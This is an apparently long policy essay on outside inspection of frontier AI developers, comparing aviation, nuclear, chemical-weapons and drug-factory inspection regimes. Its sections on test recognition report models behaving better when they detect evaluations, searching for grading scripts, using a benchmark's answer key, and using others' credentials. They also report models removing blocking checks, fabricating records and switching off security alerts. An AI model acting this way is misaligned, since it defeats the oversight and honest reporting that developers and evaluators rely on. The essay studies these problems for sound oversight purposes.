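Brundage and colleagues describe developers who test their own models as "grading their own homework". Delegation would add a regulator that authorised particular employees, set what they had to check and could revoke their authority. To supervise them well, the regulator would need to know several things that nobody outside the developers reliably knows now.

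Letting an AI developer's employees check its models would require a standard for them to apply. Alp stresses in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that aircraft testing is closely linked to showing compliance with regulations. A Boeing engineer can check whether a wing held its load for three seconds, as the rules require, but frontier AI still has no agreed rules of that kind.

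The regulator would also have to recognise which parts of a developer's work were new and risky enough that it should check them itself. Boeing's staff knew that calling MCAS a new function would attract attention. A developer could describe a new training method as a minor update, and a regulator that relied on the developer's summary might delegate tests it should have run itself. Changes made after the safety tests would be a particular problem, because the regulator would need to hear about each one and understand which results no longer held.

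No existing body combines this knowledge with the authority to use it. Britain's AISI has staff who test frontier models, but no legal power to supervise a developer's employees. The European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand information and evaluate models only since August 2026. METR and Apollo are learning from the inside how developers work, but on terms the developers agree to. Without a capable supervisor, delegation would mostly give official approval to the self-testing that developers already do.

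Governments could still adopt some of the 2020 reforms without delegating anything. They could require developers to disclose failed safety tests and late changes to a model, and penalise managers who pressure safety staff. They could also give those staff a protected way to report concerns outside the company, which Apollo's terms with OpenAI do not provide.

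## The case for negotiated access that shields secrets, as in arms control

Delegation depends on a company's engineers reporting bad news to the regulator, but arms inspectors assume that the government they are inspecting may lie to them. That government, in turn, often suspects them of spying. Countries have still accepted such inspections for decades because they agree in advance on what inspectors may see and what the host may conceal. Supporters of this precedent think similar limits could let evaluators check a developer that does not trust them with its secrets, or let rival governments check each other's AI projects.

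### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn uranium or plutonium from civilian plants into bombs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires these countries to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards. Their agreements with the agency follow the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972).

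A country first declares its nuclear material and keeps detailed accounts of it. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. Staff then measure all the plutonium on site and find 518 kg. The other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it. Inspectors make their own measurements, and the IAEA tells the country how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If the measurements could be wrong by 3 kg, a gap of 2 kg is not much evidence of theft.

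The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium. At a very large plant, ordinary measurement error over a year can exceed that, so the agency also uses cameras and seals to check that nobody moves material between visits.

The template limits inspectors on routine visits to examining the records and going to agreed "strategic points", where they can measure or monitor the material. They normally give between one day's and one week's notice, though the agency can make some visits without warning. It can use up to 50 inspector-days a year on each reactor.

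A country can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA must then propose someone else, and its board deals with repeated refusals that impede inspections. Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team carries a similar risk.

The template protects secrets partly by letting a country show inspectors its most sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. The same protection would suit AI developers well. Charnock and colleagues argue much the same for embedding AI evaluators in a developer's offices, where the developer can show them more because it can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off the site.

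### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted these safeguards, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered much more intrusive inspections. Inspectors then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier routine visits had given inspectors no way to find out what Iraq had not declared.

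The IAEA could already request "special inspections" of other places. But it had to consult the country first and get its agreement, and any dispute went to the board. When the agency asked North Korea for one in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement for countries. The IAEA said its main aim was to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. The text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), makes countries declare much more, including a description of every building on a nuclear site, a map of the site, research that uses no nuclear material, exports of specialised equipment, and their nuclear plans for the next ten years.

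Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also collect dust, soil or water at places they choose elsewhere, because enrichment leaves tiny particles that are hard to clean away. If the country cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them at a nearby place or by other means. The protocol also makes it harder to delay the approval of inspectors, since a country accepts an inspector automatically unless it objects within three months.

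In return, countries can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a bomb. The host can negotiate how inspectors check a place, but the protocol requires that the arrangements still let the IAEA obtain "credible assurance" that it contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

An AI evaluator who tests only the models a developer names is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. To fix this, the developer would have to declare all its large training runs and data centres, including those it considers irrelevant to the evaluation, and evaluators would need the right to check undeclared sites.

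### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making or keeping chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out two kinds of inspection under it.

Routine inspections cover industrial sites that governments have declared because they handle certain chemicals. According to guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, these inspections begin with a briefing of up to three hours. Inspectors then have unimpeded access to the site, within the limits of their mandate and any agreement for that plant, and can question staff and read records.

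In a challenge inspection, one member country accuses another and asks the OPCW to inspect any site there, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters majority, and the accused government has no veto. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out these rules and the longest permitted timetable for an undeclared site.

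| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW tells the government which site they want to see |
| Within 12 hours of their arrival | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The government accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that encloses all of it |
| Within 36 hours | The government brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
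| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate; if they cannot agree, the government's perimeter becomes final |
| Within 108 hours of their arrival | The government lets the inspectors into the site |

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the government agrees. A wider perimeter than the inspectors requested keeps them further away while they wait, but the government must still provide access inside the requested perimeter.

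A government can therefore have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. It could remove a lot in that time, so inspectors watch the exits from the moment they reach the perimeter. They can check departing vehicles but cannot search people or private cars. That concession probably does little harm at a chemical plant, where the evidence includes tanks and pipework too large to remove in a car.

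No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW says governments have asked for other kinds of mission in response to present-day threats. At their request, it has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Governments probably also hesitate because a request has to set out the suspected violation and the information behind it, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might face a request in return.

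Some lawyers think governments have been too cautious about requesting challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but no government has requested one in 28 years, so few were probably very worried about it. An AI treaty that relied on one country accusing another might have the same problem. Routine inspections don't require an accusation, and the OPCW carries them out every year.

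### Does this building make a banned chemical?

Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory abroad is making the nerve agent sarin. The owner says the factory makes only pesticide, using a secret process that competitors would like to copy.

The inspectors can start outside, taking soil, air and waste-water samples near the perimeter. Meanwhile, the rules allow the owner to clear papers from the offices, log off the computers and cover sensitive equipment. The rules also allow random selective access, in which the inspectors see only a certain number of rooms but choose which ones.

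If the owner of a suspect building with 20 rooms makes sarin in two of them, inspectors who can enter only six rooms, chosen at random, will miss both about 48% of the time. They would do better to sample a place where traces from every room collect, such as a shared drain or ventilation duct. Sarin breaks down in water into a chemical that ordinary pesticide production would not leave behind.

The owner can insist that the analysis show only whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The equipment then compares each sample with a library of those substances and shows only matches, so the inspectors learn nothing about the pesticide's ingredients.

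The owner still refuses to open one room, which contains the secret equipment. The government must then make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way. It could let an inspector look in from the doorway, lift part of a shroud, or offer a sample from the room's drain. If it does none of these, the inspectors will assess in their report how far the limits on access kept them from doing their job.

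Clean samples would be good evidence that nobody ever made sarin there, though not proof, because the owner might have scrubbed the building thoroughly. The owner would still have kept the process secret.

The duty to offer an alternative is worth copying even without an AI treaty. Under a rule like the convention's, OpenAI could still withhold trade secrets from Apollo, but it would have to help Apollo answer the question some other way, such as by running Apollo's search over the withheld files and reporting the number of matches.

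### Checking a training run without seeing the model

The nearest AI equivalent is a check on how much computation was used to train a model. Suppose two governments agree to limit training to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations per model. A developer claims its latest training run stayed under the limit but will not show inspectors the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its training method.

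The inspectors count 20,000 chips in the data centre, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Electricity records show that the chips ran for 50 days, or about 4.3 million seconds. Multiplying the three figures gives about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the most the chips could have performed in that time. The inspectors therefore know that the total was under the limit, but they have learned almost nothing about the model.

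But the developer might have trained the model partly in another building first. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check a training run's history. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including its checkpoints and data. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips and check that they matched this record.

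They could then pick a few stretches of the run at random and have a computer repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next. The computer would be in a secure room, disconnected from any network, and would report only whether the results matched. If the first checkpoint consisted of random numbers, as it should for a new model, the developer had not started from a model trained elsewhere.

Like the restricted chemical analysis, this gives inspectors an answer without revealing the underlying secret. Both sides must trust the same machine, since the developer will worry that it leaks and the inspectors will worry that somebody has rigged it. Nuclear experts have worked on this problem for years. Britain and Norway, for example, jointly developed a detector that would examine a warhead and show only a green or red light. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a check like Shavit's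 on a frontier model, and repeating even short stretches of a very large run could be expensive.

The method works best for claims that a machine can confirm or reject. It is much harder to use for Apollo's question of whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their controls. Somebody has to read the training tasks and judge what they encouraged, and that person would see part of how OpenAI trains its models. For questions like that, developers would have to rely mainly on the inspectors' duty of secrecy.

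### Iran after June 2025

Even a well-designed inspection requires the host to grant access. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, but its basic safeguards agreement remained in force.

The two sides signed an agreement in Cairo that September on resuming inspections. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reported that by late October inspectors were back at some sites but not at the three plants the United States had bombed. Iran cited security reasons. It also accused the IAEA of helping the attackers, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejected "vigorously". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps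 to implement the Cairo agreement and soon declared it void.

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that by then Iran had let inspectors into each of its undamaged facilities at least once since the attacks. A second war began at the end of that month, and access shrank again. In September, four governments including Britain complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026) that the IAEA did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan.

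The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had seen no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not get into the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

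The IAEA's statement resembles an auditor's disclaimer, since the agency has not concluded that Iran is building a bomb. The consequences depend on the Security Council. Russia and China opposed even adopting the agenda for a council meeting at which Grossi spoke, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

Judging safeguards by Iran alone would be unfair. The IAEA called the attacks on Iran's sites unprecedented, and Grossi told the council that the agency's inspectors had worked at more than 1,400 facilities worldwide in the previous year. Iran's fear for the security of bombed sites is understandable, though it is a weaker excuse for closing undamaged ones. A government that let foreigners map its AI data centres might also worry about bombing or sabotage.

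The case does show that inspectors can still contribute a lot after they lose access. From its earlier measurements, the IAEA could report that Iran had held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Governments therefore know how much material they need to find, but the agency has had no power to make Iran show it.

### Treaties for AI, and the problem of copies

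Several researchers have proposed ways to verify an international agreement on AI, and most of the proposals involve inspecting the chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments have managed with nuclear weapons. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments could expand it quickly in a crisis.

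*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and secret data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. Inspectors in Iraq had also needed evidence of secret sites. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would go further by banning the largest training runs and gathering AI chips in declared, monitored sites.

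Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded evaluators could check whether developers were keeping any future promises to slow AI development. A company could accept such checks without a treaty, but the evaluators working there could not tell it whether a rival abroad was slowing down too.

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that a model is information. Uranium is hard to make, and if a kilogram leaves a factory, the accounts will eventually show a gap if the measurements are good enough. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The copy could fit on a few portable drives, which a person could carry past the exit checks of a chemical weapons inspection without being searched.

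Counting chips avoids part of this problem. Nobody can copy a chip as they would a file, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and tens of thousands running together use a lot of electricity. This makes a frontier training run harder to hide than a stolen model, though smuggled chips or a run spread over many small sites could still escape notice.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips would do little to control copies that already exist. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually permit more dangerous models. A uranium limit does not weaken in this way, because the amount needed for a bomb changes very little. Arms control therefore offers a plausible way to enforce a limit on new training runs if governments keep lowering the limit, but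 it would help much less once somebody has copied a dangerous model.

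## The case against borrowing from other industries

Sceptics think AI differs too much from older industries for those industries' inspection methods to work on it. Counting chips, for example, reveals how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but very little about how the model behaves. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, lists four traits that no other single field of risk management combines. AI changes unusually fast, malicious people try to misuse it, its risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, and much of the harm could fall on people outside the company. The commentary still argues that each trait has a parallel somewhere, such as the speed of financial markets or the attackers in cybersecurity, but considers nuclear power a poor model because reactors change so slowly.

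If some of the sceptics' objections are right, inspection would be nearly useless however much access inspectors had. Others show only that prompting a finished model reveals too little, which is a reason to give inspectors more access than they get in other industries.

### Missing standards and a short accident record

A financial auditor can point to the rule a company broke, but an AI evaluator usually can't. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. Evaluators have not agreed on what their reports should include. A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore dismiss it as one group's opinion.

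Bank examiners also started with few rules. American regulators had no explicit numerical capital requirements until 1981. For more than a century before that, examiners relied largely on their own judgement of whether a bank had enough capital. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because thousands of banks failed in the 1930s. Inspectors can gather useful facts before anyone agrees on a standard, but without one they will find it harder to insist on changes.

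Aircraft certifiers can also use decades of crash investigations to work out which tests matter. The sceptics are right that frontier AI has no such history, and that nobody can yet show that a particular check on a model prevents accidents. But nuclear inspectors have had few serious accidents to study either, and they learn a lot from smaller faults, such as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

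AI developers have plenty of smaller faults to learn from. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI used AI agents to audit its models and found that some had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. In a separate case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

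OpenAI chose to publish these cases, and outsiders do not know how many others it or its competitors have kept private. Inspectors with access to every developer's incident records could start to build the accident history that AI lacks.

### Findings that expire

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 November, all within about ten weeks. The AEF-1 standard says that 20 business days are often necessary for an evaluation, and a team that spent that long on each model would need 12 weeks.

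Evaluators may also test a version that the public never uses. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR received an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. By then Anthropic was already using a newer model internally.

Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse when their conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. They would look again after a new release or a serious incident, while software monitored whatever changes fastest. AISI suggests testing again when a model beats previous records on general benchmarks, when the developer connects it to new tools, or when outside research gives users new ways to make it more capable.

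Suppose evaluators report on 1 September that a developer's monitors cover all its internal agents, and that this finding holds only while those agents cannot start other agents. If the developer adds that ability on 20 September, the finding lapses until someone checks the monitors again. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer knows about the change before the evaluators do. Either the developer must be required to tell them, or they need enough access to notice it themselves.

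Bank supervisors have long dealt with a similar problem. A large bank makes new loans and trades every day, so an examiner who certified its whole balance sheet could not expect the result to hold for a month. Examiners therefore pay close attention to how the bank measures and limits its risks, which changes more slowly. Fast change is a rather weak argument against ongoing supervision, though it is a good one against one-off certificates.

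Some products may be impossible to inspect properly, however long inspectors take. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, discuss banks that rent AI models from other companies. Neither the bank nor its regulator can fully inspect such a model. Juneja and Sane expect that if regulators demanded more documentation, banks would choose models that are easy to document or put off using AI. Instead, they propose requiring banks to use AI in ways that let people observe the results, trace them to a cause and reverse them.

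Juneja and Sane give the example of a bank whose AI decides which late borrowers get a phone call from an employee and which get a cheap automated message. The model keeps retraining, so a quarterly review might reveal a problem only after it had affected thousands of accounts. They would have the bank keep a few accounts on the old method for comparison, and record which version of the model made each decision and how the decision turned out. If one group of customers began to get fewer calls and fall further behind, the bank could trace the problem to a version and switch back the same day.

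AI developers could do something similar by logging what their internal agents do and releasing each update to a few users first. But this approach works only for reversible harm, and Juneja and Sane would keep stricter rules for harm that cannot be reversed. A developer can withdraw a bad update, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Supervisors would also still be necessary, although they would inspect different things and would need access to the logs.

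### Companies that know more than their inspectors

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. Developers have an interest in saying this, but Apollo Research, whose business is outside evaluation, also concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders could.

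It is difficult to hire inspectors who know as much as the companies they inspect. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who used to work on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

Inspectors in other industries also know less than the companies they inspect. A bank knows its borrowers better than any examiner does, and Boeing has far more engineers than the FAA. An inspector can find a fault without being able to build the product, as METR did at Anthropic. Apollo adds that outsiders who study scheming (a model's secret pursuit of its own aims) can pool what they learn from several developers. They can do this only if such assessments become normal practice, because pooling requires access to more than one developer.

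The 737 MAX is a better example for the sceptics, because the FAA did not know enough to ask about the weaknesses in MCAS. A duty to disclose, like the one Congress imposed in 2020, helps with that. The shortage of experts is harder to fix, and a regulator gains little from disclosures its staff can't understand.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect a test and act differently, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but AI models seem to learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

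Some of the clearest evidence comes from 2025, when Apollo and OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from one large reinforcement learning run (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). The model wrote that it might be in a test 2% of the time at the early checkpoint and 20.6% of the time at the late one. The late checkpoint also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

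To find out whether recognising a test changes how models behave, the researchers also edited the models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being in a test, and rarer when they added such passages to reasoning that had none. This is good evidence that the models behaved better partly because they recognised a test. The experiment does not measure how large the effect is in ordinary use, where nobody edits a model's reasoning, and Hobbhahn notes that removing the visible passages may leave hidden awareness in place.

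Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models several hundred records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models were asked to make this judgment, so the figures do not show whether they think about tests unprompted or act on the thought.

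Models also recognise tests more often than they mention them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

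Looking inside the model may eventually solve this problem, but current methods are unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to test such methods, and none that they tried consistently detected when the model recognized an evaluation without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that internal signs of recognition in six open models barely matched what the models wrote.

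Some researchers have found much less evidence of the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models mentioned tests in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the rate in another set of tests "extremely low". Both counted only what models wrote, so they may have missed cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. Still, they suggest the rate depends heavily on the task.

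### How much recognition changes behaviour

It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an account of an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition. Some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that the increase might have a benign explanation, because asking whether a request is a test may help the model spot misuse. Anthropic also described the effects in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, as modest.

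A small experiment in November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34% without it. The rate for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice called it very tentative.

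OpenAI published an opposite result that month. According to Infobae, its researchers tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

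The models seem to have done worse because many misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they had matched tests to real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. Still, their result means evaluators cannot assume that a model is worse in real use than in a test.

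### What a test can still establish

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out which safety claims still hold when a model can recognise tests. A model that helps a tester write a working cyberattack has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that the model rarely misbehaves is much less secure. Suppose a model deceives testers in 5% of cases and the developer's limit is 10%. If it deceives people 20 percentage points more often when it sees no sign of a test, the real rate is 25%. Running the same test more times would not reveal this.

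Scores on ability tests can also mislead. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research benchmark, identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

Evaluators can refuse to draw a conclusion from tests they don't trust, which a financial auditor would call a disclaimer of opinion. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

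They can also make tests more realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent to Anthropic, and then built a copy of the tool. When they gave models ordinary programming tasks in the copy, the models could barely distinguish the results from AISI's real use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But models could still recognise as tests the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, which were the ones AISI most wanted to test. AISI found no sabotage, but warned that a model might hold back unless it was confident of not getting caught.

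Evaluators would do better if developers shared more information with them. Anthropic could have given AISI the details of its tool so that AISI didn't have to work them out. OpenAI's researchers could compare tests with real use because they had Codex's records, which outsiders with only API access don't have. Embedded evaluators could read logs of a model's ordinary work inside the company. Those logs would contain few rare, dangerous situations, so evaluators would still need tests for such situations.

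Developers also know things about test recognition that they do not publish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, its automated reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and an inspector with a right to ask could have pressed for an answer.

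Apollo Research (2026) also concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends standard access for them too, and adds that policymakers should keep models' reasoning readable and strengthen safeguards after release. A model's ability to recognize tests is therefore a serious objection to relying on API tests, but a much weaker one to inspecting the developer, because it does not alter the company's incident records or what its staff remember.

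### Few companies, and rivals abroad

Five or six developers make most frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses access to a large part of the industry, even if it takes no money from any of them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

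Other inspectors also depend on a few large companies. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in its favour, so legal powers do not fully remove the danger of this dependence. But an FAA engineer does not need Boeing's invitation to do the job. A small industry is also cheaper to inspect. Teams of 12 at six developers would need only 72 people, though finding that many with the right skills could take a while.

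Some politicians worry more about competition with China, as President Trump did when he postponed his order on model reviews. If only American developers had to admit inspectors, they would face costs and delays that their Chinese competitors avoided. The costs would hardly matter to a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but a long delay might matter.

Regulators in other industries reduce this problem by applying the same rules to foreign companies that want to sell in their country. The FDA inspects factories abroad, and Airbus needs the FAA's approval before American airlines can fly its aircraft. When China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and the inspectors got access in 2022. Such a threat would work less well against a Chinese developer that publishes its models'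 weights, because people can download them from anywhere.

Chinese models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly as much as American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The American and Chinese governments therefore both have reason to want better ways of checking models, even if neither is ready to let the other's inspectors in.

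## Must access be backed by law?

Every outside evaluator who has worked inside a frontier developer did so with the developer's agreement, and none could have forced the developer to let them in. Reformers disagree about whether evaluators need a legal right of access.

Some think contracts and a developer's concern for its reputation can together produce good access. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff office space, company hardware and internal tools. It also said its employees should share information with them, except for a few categories such as model designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. No law required any of this, and a legislature would have struggled to write such detailed instructions.

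Requiring assessments by law might even make them worse. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only meeting a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

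Others think voluntary access will fail when it matters most. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others told Senate leaders that the developers' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. METR admitted to the same worry in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

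Some developers support legislation rather than relying on contracts alone. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on outside evaluators, and that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

O'Shaughnessy's warning is fair, but it mostly concerns developers that would otherwise have done more than the minimum. A contract can't secure access to a developer that refuses to sign it. Legal powers can also coexist with cooperation. Banks usually follow their supervisors' informal advice, no doubt partly because they know the supervisors could take harsher action.

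### What the law can compel

A regulator's mildest power is to demand documents. The company searches its own files, so the regulator may never find out if the company leaves one out. If an American company ignores the demand, the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce it.

Sworn testimony goes further because the questioner can follow up on a vague answer, and a witness who lies commits perjury. People, but not companies, can refuse to incriminate themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can demand both documents and testimony, and Tom's Guide says it has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

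A right of entry also lets inspectors look at things nobody mentioned. Seizure lets the authorities remove goods or original records so the company can't sell or alter them. Criminal penalties are the strongest tool because they can apply to individual managers, and prison is likely to deter a manager more than a fine deters a rich company.

### Getting into a drug factory

American drug law uses most of these powers, but Congress needed several attempts to make them work. Under the 1938 law, FDA inspectors had to ask for and get permission to enter a factory. When the president of an apple-processing company in Yakima, Washington, refused, prosecutors charged him with a crime. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled for him because it found the law too confusing to enforce. The law seemed to punish people for refusing permission that inspectors had to ask for. Congress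 removed the need for permission in 1953. AI evaluators today are in roughly the same position as FDA inspectors before that change, because they need a company's permission to get access.

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now sets out the right of entry. An inspector who shows credentials and a written notice can enter at reasonable times, without needing to suspect a violation, and examine the equipment, materials and labels. In a factory that makes prescription drugs, the inspector can also examine records, processes and controls.

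The section also bars inspectors from demanding financial data, prices, sales data other than shipment data, and personnel data other than the qualifications of technical and professional staff. It excludes some research data too, but not data on new drugs that the FDA's rules require companies to report or open to inspection.

An AI law could copy most of these exclusions with little effect on evaluations, because an evaluator rarely needs to know what a developer charges or what it pays its staff. But a broad exclusion for research would be a serious mistake, because it could have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

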